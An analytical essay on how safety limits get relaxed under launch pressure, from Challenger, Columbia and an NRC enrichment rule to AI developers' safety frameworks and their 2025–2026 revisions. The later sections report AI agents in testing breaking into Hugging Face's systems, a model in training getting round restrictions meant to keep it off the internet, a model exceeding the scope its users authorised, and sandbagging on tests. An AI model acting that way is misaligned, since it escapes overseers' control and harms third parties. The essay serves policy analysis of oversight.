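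The July 2026 proposal contains a case closer to a lost rationale. Water can help to start a chain reaction, but shippers of uranium hexafluoride, a raw material for reactor fuel, don't have to consider the effect of water leaking into a container if the uranium is enriched to no more than 5%. According to the NRC, this limit reflects standard practice in the industry and around the world, and was never derived from the effect of leaking water. An engineer who didn't know this might assume that somebody had calculated 5% as the safe level.

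The agency proposes to raise the limit to 10% without calculating how much water would be dangerous at each level of enrichment. It relies instead on the cylinders, which already have to pass accident tests. Those carrying uranium enriched above 5% would also need an extra protective feature, such as a device that shields the valve. NRC staff had originally recommended leaving the rule alone, partly because they counted only the costs of rulemaking and licensing. They changed their minds after the industry pointed out how much shipping costs mattered.

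This is a legitimate way to deal with a number that nobody derived. If a barrier reliably keeps the water out, the exact enrichment matters less, and engineers can test a barrier. But safety must then be demonstrated for the cylinder instead of the number, so the new limit is only as reliable as the accident tests and the extra feature on the valve.

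## Deciding when the launch date is close

Testing fuel cladding took years, and NASA was able to study its hydrogen limit between two missions. A team that runs into a limit a few days before a launch has far less time.

The date also affects which limits people examine. In launch week, people question only the limits that are in the way, so the ones under discussion are mostly ones somebody wants to loosen. A limit that is too loose doesn't hold up the launch, so it gets no attention. Even if an organisation's limits are too loose as often as they are too strict, its last-minute reviews will mostly find ones that are too strict.

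When a launch is days away, there is no time to collect evidence that takes a month, so people argue over the data they already have. If the launch will go ahead unless somebody stops it, the burden of proof can shift to whoever objects, without anyone deciding that it should.

### Challenger, 27 January 1986

The Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, kept hot gas from escaping through each joint. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, so an O-ring had to press into the gap within a fraction of a second. After several flights, engineers had found eroded O-rings, or soot where gas had blown past the primary O-ring (blow-by).

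The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct the evening before Challenger's last launch. NASA had called off that day's attempt because of crosswinds and planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, heard about the cold at around 2:30 p.m. By 8:45 that evening they were presenting charts by telephone to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters.

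Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. That was their calculated temperature on the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, which had produced the worst blow-by. The grease between two of its O-rings had turned black along a 110-degree arc of the joint. Everyone on the call therefore knew the reason for the 53°F threshold, but it marked only the limit of their flight experience. Lund said afterwards that his engineers did not know how much colder they could go.

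People cited several other temperatures that night or in later testimony, and they referred to different things:

| Figure | What it measured | Where it came from | What it showed about the joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53°F (12°C) | O-ring temperature | Coldest previous flight | The joint had survived once, with the worst blow-by so far |
| 40–90°F (4–32°C) | Disputed: the average temperature of the propellant, or that of the whole motor | Motor specification | Nothing, if it covered only the propellant |
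| 40°F (4°C) | Putty and O-rings together | Firing of a development motor | The lowest such test the booster manager knew of, and workers had smoothed the putty first |
| 31°F (−1°C) | Outside air | Launch commit criteria for the whole Shuttle | Nothing specific |
| 30°F (−1°C) | An O-ring in a full-size groove | Two tests with cold gas | An O-ring could seal in a test device, which was not a real joint |

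None of these figures qualified the assembled joint for the cold that forecasters expected, and there was no launch criterion for the joint's temperature.

The sharpest disagreement was over what the 40°F specification applied to. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that it applied to the whole motor, and he doubted that every part had passed tests even at 40. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, replied that it applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55. McDonald called this asinine because such a large mass of propellant insulates itself so well that several hours at 100 below zero would lower its average temperature by only a few degrees.

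If McDonald was right, the launch would break the limit. If Mulloy was right, the limit covered only the propellant and no limit covered the joint, so meeting it was no reassurance about the O-rings. McDonald had been on the programme for less than three years and was relying on his impression of the specification. From the testimony, this looks like an *unconsulted* rationale, because two people argued about what a number meant when somebody could have looked up what its authors had written.

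The 31°F limit on air temperature didn't stop the launch either. The forecast was below the limit, but NASA delayed the launch by two hours because of ice, and the air had warmed to 36°F by liftoff. Inspectors on the pad that morning had measured about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. They didn't report these readings because no criterion covered the boosters' surface temperature. After the accident, Thiokol calculated that the failed joint had been at 16°F, according to the U.S. House of Representatives.

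### The argument for launching

Mulloy explained at length to the Rogers Commission why he had challenged the 53°F limit. He saw no correlation between blow-by and temperature, because a flight at 75°F had it too. He expected that if the primary O-ring was slow to seal, the escaping gas would push the secondary one into place before the joint had opened much. And after the cold flight a year earlier, Thiokol itself had advised NASA that the next launch might suffer the same damage but was still acceptable.

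The point about the 75°F flight is weaker than it sounds because it considers only flights with damage. The Commission's findings, which O-Rings USA reproduces, also count the undamaged ones. Four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damaged O-rings, as did all three colder launches. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the three coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 2%. Choosing the dividing line after looking at the data exaggerates such a pattern, but this one was still a good reason to delay the launch.

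The argument about the secondary O-ring depended on timing. Marshall's engineers estimated that the joint stayed nearly closed for the first 0.17 seconds. Thiokol had tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. In the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, the engineer Roger Boisjoly recalled that the seals lost contact for several seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. The rubber was too slow at either temperature, so the boosters relied on gas pressure to push the O-rings into place.

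These results suggest that 53°F might have been too low a limit. Joseph Sutter, a member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the seal was perhaps "tender" even at 80°F, and Mulloy agreed. Mulloy had been right that the 53°F limit was poorly supported, but that meant it could have been too low as well as too high.

Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing criteria, and that NASA might not be able to launch until April under such a rule. His objection has some merit, because a permanent rule would have affected every later winter launch, and one evening is not long enough to derive it.

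NASA could have postponed this one launch without setting a permanent rule, and a one-off delay needs much less evidence than a new limit. At 5:45 the evening before the launch, Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. That would hardly have been enough, since the joint was still far below 53°F when NASA launched at 11:38, but NASA could also have waited a few days for warmer weather.

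### How the recommendation reversed

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line, called the data inconclusive and recommended launching.

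Lund later explained to the Rogers Commission that in every earlier review he had been expected to show that the boosters were ready. That night he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. Boisjoly had been asked for numbers but had only those on his charts, though he had been trying to get more data since October.

No amount of data could have proved that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them did not fail the next day, so any proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

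Mulloy denied that anyone had reversed the burden of proof. He said he questioned every recommendation in the same way, and that the schedule had played no part. He may well have been sincere. But when the data is thin, equally tough questions favor the default, which that night was to launch, because no one can show that launching is either safe or unsafe.

Most of the evidence that the launch date itself drove the decision is indirect. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a page by the consultancy Aerossurance, notes that nobody proved the allegations of political pressure to launch. The Commission did conclude that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

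The officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. They also didn't know that Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if the criteria had included the 53°F limit. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

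### Criteria that bend to fit the schedule

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman argued that the O-rings were part of a wider pattern. When engineering couldn't keep up with the launch schedule, he wrote, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time", with an apparently logical argument for each change.

His most detailed example is a set of turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two samples to run without failure for twice as long as the part would be allowed to run in service. Then inspectors found cracked blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Halving that time, as the rule implied, would have given a limit of about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375.

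People defended the 1,900-second limit as conservative because it was half the 3,800 seconds that one turbine had run without cracks. But two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Feynman noted that the limit had to stay high because one of Challenger's engines would be very close to it by the end of its flight.

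NASA then stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a broken blade. By that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the engines might be safe if inspectors checked every blade, since cracks seemed to grow slowly. The engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but he objected that nobody knew how much of the original factor of two was left.

Feynman made a similar point about the O-rings. On the January 1985 flight, gas had eroded a third of an O-ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring would still seal until it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The designers did not intend the beam to crack at all, so they had not designed the remaining two-thirds as a safety margin.

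### Columbia and the debris requirement

In the case of Columbia, lost on 1 February 2003, the original limit was strict and its reason was well known. The Shuttle's specification did not allow the external fuel tank to shed debris from critical areas during launch, apart from normal wear of its insulation by heat, because the orbiter's heat shield was fragile and was not designed to withstand significant impacts.

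The tank shed foam from the beginning. After Columbia's first flight in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. NASA never withdrew the requirement, but after each safe landing technicians repaired the damage and managers cleared the next flight. Managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem and an accepted risk.

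In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off near the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank, and it dented one of the boosters. NASA had previously classed foam loss from that spot as an in-flight anomaly, which meant it had to be resolved. This time managers instead assigned someone to study the cause, and launched two more missions before the answer was due. On the second, foam from the same spot hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after liftoff, and the damaged wing failed during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

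The deadline was 19 February 2004, the planned launch date of a module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. NASA's credibility with the White House and Congress depended on meeting it, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the day. Columbia was on a research flight that wasn't going to the station, but an unresolved anomaly could have delayed the station missions.

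It is hard to show that any particular manager put the date ahead of safety. Managers justified flying after the October incident by saying that nothing had changed and that no earlier foam strike had endangered a crew. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, called that rationale lousy in an email while Columbia was in orbit. The rationale did not address why the foam came off or how large a piece the wing could withstand.

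### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the O-ring decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and described a pattern she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers saw something the design did not allow and officially recognised the added risk. They reviewed the evidence and decided the risk was acceptable, and NASA launched. The next time something similar happened, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. On her account, people mostly followed the rules, and no single step looked reckless to them.

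The O-ring records fit the theory well. The U.S. House of Representatives dates one such step to 8 March 1984, when NASA and Thiokol accepted an "allowable degree of erosion" for a part that was not supposed to erode. Columbia is better evidence for the theory, because the same thing happened to a different component, years after Vaughan described it, in an agency that had tried to reform.

The main objection is that this argument relies on hindsight. Everyone who reads about the O-rings knows that they destroyed Challenger, so each step looks like a warning. NASA accepted thousands of known risks in the same way, and most of them never caused an accident. If the cracked turbine blades had destroyed Challenger instead, people would now cite the 1,375-second limit as the obvious mistake.

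A decision about ice that same morning is a partial check on this. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch with so much ice on the pad, because no Shuttle had launched in those conditions. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and NASA went ahead. The Rogers Commission found that the ice did not cause the accident, but still criticised NASA for appearing to require proof that the launch was unsafe. The Commission was right to judge the decision by what people knew when they made it, because requiring such proof is just as bad a practice when nothing goes wrong.

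Normalisation can also look much like ordinary learning, since engineers often discover that a limit is too strict and are right to relax it. NASA's higher hydrogen limit would probably be a textbook case of deviance if the rocket had caught fire. A fair test that doesn't depend on the outcome is to ask what changed between the old standard and the new one. Somebody had tried to ignite the gas in the hydrogen case, while the only thing that had changed for the foam was the number of safe landings.

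Some people also think Vaughan's explanation excuses individuals too easily. Boisjoly hadn't come to see the damage as normal, and he had warned his superiors in writing that the seals could cause a catastrophe. According to the Online Ethics Center, he also recalled that Thiokol's engineering management considered the seal test results too sensitive to release. That sounds more like managers keeping bad news quiet than like a shared blind spot. Both could be true, because gradual acceptance explains why managers felt comfortable before 27 January, but much less about how they treated engineers who told them to stop.

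### Experiments on near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested part of this explanation on people who had no stake in a launch. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure.

Students, NASA employees and contractors in the first study rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower after a failure. Luck separated the near miss from the failure, so the ratings partly reflected the manager's luck.

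Further experiments tested whether near misses also change people's choices. Participants received data on how often a hazard had caused failures, then decided whether to take the risk. Some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, which was the part left out for the comparison group, according to the Dillon and Tinsley supplement. Those who read it were more likely to choose the riskier option.

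Part of that change could be sensible. Suppose somebody thinks a hazard's failure rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, which averages 30%. After one escape, the probability of the lower rate rises to 64%, and the average falls to about 24%. But someone who already knows the failure rate learns nothing more about it from an escape. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating explained their results and concluded that it did not. People felt safer without necessarily believing that the probability of failure had fallen.

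Near misses don't always have this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) covers hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The same flight can be described as "the foam missed the wing by luck" or "the foam did no serious damage", so the wording used in the review matters.

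The experiments are good evidence that a near miss can make people bolder even without production pressure. They are weaker evidence about launch decisions, where experts spend hours on the data and colleagues can object. They also can't show how much a deadline adds, because they varied only whether people had news of near misses.

### Rules fixed in advance

The simplest protection is to decide what will stop a launch, and who has to prove what, before anyone knows which answer would be convenient. NASA's lightning criteria and its hydrogen limit both work this way.

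Such rules cover only hazards that somebody thought of. Challenger's launch criteria had a temperature limit for the batteries used to recover the boosters, but none for the boosters' joints. McDonald had assumed that NASA would not launch if any component was outside the conditions it had been qualified for. That general rule would have stopped the launch without anyone having to derive an O-ring limit overnight.

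The rule might also stop nearly every launch if it applied to every part, because something is always slightly new. It seems more workable for parts whose failure would kill the crew, which NASA already listed. The rule should also specify what counts as a no. Rockwell's managers thought that saying "we cannot assure that it is safe" would stop the launch, but NASA's managers took it as a contractor raising a concern. Counting anything short of a clear yes as a no would remove that ambiguity.

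### Independent technical authority

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the Shuttle's technical requirements and decide all waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This addresses the conflict Lund faced, because he was in charge of the engineering judgement but was also part of the management of a company whose customer wanted to launch.

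Feynman had already found a similar arrangement working in the Shuttle's flight software, where a separate verification group tested each release as if it were a hostile customer and treated any error as very serious. He saw none of the gradual self-deception that he saw with the boosters and engines. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because so many flights had gone well. An independent group can apparently maintain a standard for years, but it still needs someone to defend its budget.

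Making safety reviewers independent doesn't settle who makes the final decision. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the Shuttle Discovery, because foam on the tank's ice/frost ramps might come off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if the heat shield was damaged, and that waiting would create worse schedule pressure before the Shuttle's retirement in 2010. The flight went well, but one successful flight is little evidence that he was right. The objection did reach the person who made the decision, and he had to give his reasons publicly, neither of which happened with the Challenger launch in 1986.

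Reforms of this kind can also seem more effective than they are. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues warned in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (August 2005) that checking NASA's response to the Columbia recommendations one at a time might give an impression of accomplishment that did not reflect the whole effort. A few weeks earlier, the first Shuttle to fly since the accident had again shed a large piece of foam.

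Extra checks also have drawbacks. Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager who helped lead NASA's cultural reforms after Columbia, wrote on a NASA blog that everybody now had a "stop work" card to play, and that there was much more bureaucracy. He thought safety had improved, but warned that perfecting one thing takes effort away from other work that is critical to get right.

### A freeze on changing limits

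An organisation could also forbid changes to safety limits within, say, 30 days of a launch. This removes the temptation to re-derive a limit just before launch, when everybody wants the same answer. A manager under pressure to change a limit can also cite the rule instead of arguing about the evidence.

The freeze should apply only to loosening limits. When Mulloy complained about a new criterion on the eve of launch, he was in effect appealing to a freeze to block a stricter limit. If new evidence suggests that a limit is too loose, the team has to be able to stop the launch, even if it doesn't yet know the right number.

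It should also cover waivers and new interpretations, or people will use those instead. NASA kept the rule against failed turbine blades but redefined "failed". For the foam, it kept the debris requirement but reclassified the breach.

A freeze is costly when the limit is too strict. In the earlier cost model, which uses invented figures, wrongly relaxing a limit costs $1 billion on average. If the freeze delays a launch by a week and costs $10 million, it is worthwhile when the chance that the relaxation is unsound exceeds 1%. If the delay means missing a planetary launch window and costs $300 million, that chance has to exceed 30%. Requests made in launch week are probably unsound more often than most, but not necessarily more than 30% of the time.

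Keeping a limit can occasionally be dangerous too. For example, draining and refilling a rocket's tanks exposes workers to a hazard and stresses the seals. The freeze should therefore have a narrow exception. A sensible one would require physical evidence that did not exist when the freeze began, which rules out citing earlier flights under the same conditions, and approval from someone outside the programme who isn't responsible for the launch date.

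The start of the freeze is also a deadline, and teams will hurry to loosen limits just before it. An organisation can reduce this rush by reviewing its binding limits soon after each launch, when the next deadline is furthest away and fresh measurements are available. That review could include a few limits that nobody has complained about, since some of them may be too loose.

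## What AI developers have done with their own thresholds

AI developers also have launch dates to meet, and since 2023 they have written their own safety limits. They publish these limits in frameworks, policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The limits are new enough that companies can usually still ask the people who chose them, so any gaps in the published reasons were probably there from the start.

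### The reasons companies have published

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the capability thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and concluded that companies had set them "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". For cyberattacks, for example, a model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". It crosses the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Because one threshold depends on harm and the other on ability, a model could cross one and not the other. Neither definition contains a number, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the threshold is in the right place.

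In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) noted that most attempts to identify tripwire capabilities came from companies, "with little explanation of how they were arrived at". He hoped that public analyses of threats, costs and benefits would eventually replace these attempts.

Critics have also found thresholds hard to justify. When Anterola and colleagues tried to derive them from expected harm, they found too little evidence to support a figure for biological weapons. They produced figures for cyberattacks but describe the inputs as illustrative. Some of the justification is therefore missing because nobody has the data. A company can't fix that by writing a longer policy, but it could state which parts of a threshold are judgement.

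*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The reactor vessel limits had a stated risk target that engineers could work back from. Without such a target, a company can't show that its threshold is strict enough.

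These scores measure whether a company has put a commitment in writing, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A young field will also compare poorly with aviation, but immature science can't be the whole explanation, because a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has relaxed one of its thresholds and explained why. Its first policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication, which roughly means copying themselves to other computers and keeping themselves running. In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts further testing. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the original as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while the company learned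 more about the threats. Anthropic had since concluded that the level of ability it first chose did not require the stronger safeguards.

The same revision removed the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's earlier method, because the company decided that the science of evaluation could not support a precise estimate of how far current models were from a threshold. Anthropic now asks for informal estimates of how much a model will improve with further research. The changelog gives no origin for the factor of six. Dropping a number that nobody can defend is honest, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has kept to an informal estimate, as they could with the sixfold buffer.

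Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over better tests. That reason is stronger than most because it came from experience.

### Thin justification and lost rationale

Neither Anthropic's changelog nor the outside assessments describe a developer that had forgotten why it set a threshold. This is weak evidence that no developer ever has, because a company would have little reason to publicise such a lapse.

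In public, companies generally name the hazard a threshold addresses, such as a novice building a biological weapon, but don't explain how they chose the level. By Anthropic's own account, the replication threshold was *never derived*. For most of the others, an outsider can't distinguish *never derived* from *unrecorded*, because the company may have reasoning it hasn't published.

A company with a thin justification can still ask its staff what they were thinking and write down the answer before they leave.

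### OpenAI's framework, April 2025

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in late 2023. It announced a revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025 and released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day.

OpenAI's revision kept thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and reduced the levels to two, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model could open up new routes, so it needs safeguards during development as well.

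OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products. It put autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) into a research category because they did not yet meet its criteria.

Those criteria are the closest thing to a published rationale. A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The criteria explain why OpenAI tracks a hazard, but not why a threshold is set where it is. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense, because nobody can enforce a threshold on something they can't measure. But a hazard can then stay outside the main rules because the tests for it are poor. Sandbagging is an awkward case, because a model that does it well would make the other tests unreliable too.

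The clause that attracted the most attention concerns competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase.

A sensible argument for this is that withholding a model prevents much less harm if anyone can already get similar dangerous help from a rival's. But nobody can measure overall risk precisely enough to notice a small increase. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, it would rise by 63% in total, though each increase might go unnoticed. NASA's managers similarly judged each foam strike against the strikes they had already accepted.

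The revision also followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may be right, since a computer can run in an hour tests that took people a week, but automation helps only with abilities that somebody already knows how to test for. If a shorter process is less likely to find a dangerous ability, the threshold has become looser in practice even though its wording is the same.

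### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which specifies how a model must be protected against theft once it crosses certain capability thresholds. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 measures.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's standard for preventing such theft originally required no protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state. The revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic did not change the thresholds, but it reduced what it had to do after crossing them.

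Anthropic recorded fairly specific reasons. The danger from biological weapons depends on many people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on nearly any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, its main worry was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

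The point about employees leaves out the possibility that a single thief could post the weights online, which would let large numbers of people use the unguarded model. Anthropic might answer that a spy would keep a stolen model secret. That is plausible for a government but less so for somebody with a grudge.

The timing also looks bad, because nothing in the explanation depends on evidence that was new in May 2025. Anthropic could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. But people often notice that a requirement is badly drafted only when they have to meet it. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) also notes that Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 measures even though it had decided that the concerning behaviour it found in Opus 4 posed no major new risks. A company trying to avoid the requirements would more likely have used that decision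 as a reason to wait.

Newman and colleagues argue that private companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding what is safe enough, because the risks fall on everybody. In this case, an outside body could have asked whether the change needed to happen before the release.

### Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic ended that promise on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, after releasing Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month.

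The new version still lists capability thresholds, but it separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to adopting the stricter ones on its own. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if its own safeguards are worse and it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have good ones.

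Anthropic's reason was that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security levels without government help, in which case the old promise might have required a very long pause.

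The argument is reasonable if rivals are close behind and noticeably less careful. But a company that wants to continue can nearly always find a rival like this, and outsiders can't easily check the claim. If every developer waits for the others to pause, none will. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

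Version 3.0 also dropped cyberattacks from the policy's list. In the previous version, Anthropic wrote that such abilities could pose serious risks but that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic removed the category without settling the question. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but the policy does not commit it to do anything in response to the results. Because Anthropic never set a value, this threshold was *never derived* and had no rationale that could be lost.

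One possible defence of leaving out cyberattacks is that they alone are not catastrophic enough for a policy about the very worst outcomes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understood that argument but still found the omission "odd, even now" in August 2026. By then, OpenAI's next model was approaching the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks.

This version is by far the largest revision, but its changelog entry is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate web page for the reasons. Smaller changes got whole paragraphs. Anyone who keeps only the policy will have the introduction's general argument about competitors but no explanation for the missing cyber threshold.

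Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish regular reports that justify its decisions. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the first report about automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models carried a very low risk of catastrophe in this area, but called the report's evidence for this conclusion "inadequate". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

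### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra, August to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It also decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite to GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model that was nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

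A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI kept the threshold and acted on it. It resumed the large run on 28 August and declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model, but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

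New evidence justified a review of OpenAI's framework whatever the launch schedule, although rewriting a framework just as a model reaches one of its thresholds invites suspicion. The safeguards for High models apply before deployment, as if the danger begins when customers get access, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. That part of the framework's rationale seems outdated. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November, so whether it will tighten or loosen its thresholds is unknown.

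On 20 September a model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later discussed holding the model back.

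OpenAI made this decision closer to a planned release than any of the others, and against its own commercial interest. It stopped the release because of how the model behaved rather than how capable it was, and the problem was not among the three hazards for which the 2025 framework had thresholds. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping anyway, since the lack of a written rule would have been a poor reason to go ahead.

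The drawback is that outsiders don't know what result would have been good enough. If OpenAI releases a later model that exceeds its authority half as often, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model met the original standard or OpenAI changed it. OpenAI plans to require a safety case with stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow releases. The safety case would be a natural place to state the standard.

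### Anthropic's research threshold, July to November 2026

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Since October 2024, the documented hazard has been that progress could become too fast for anyone to evaluate new risks in time. The company has still revised the threshold's definition at least four times.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
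| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

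Under the July definition, doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to research.

Anthropic made the July change after asking what should happen if AI tools greatly sped up research while something else slowed it down. For example, AI might double the pace while a chip shortage halved it, so that progress looked constant. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, because the threshold exists to catch self-reinforcing progress. Of these revisions, this one comes closest to re-derivation, since Anthropic settled the wording by reconsidering the hazard. The change also loosens the threshold in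 that case, and the danger would still be there if the chip shortage ended.

On 2 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it might imminently meet the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the version filed a week earlier had no such warning. Anthropic also disclosed that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it might rewrite the policy. A prospectus lists risks partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and a claim of very fast progress can also appeal to investors, so it is hard to know how much to read into the wording.

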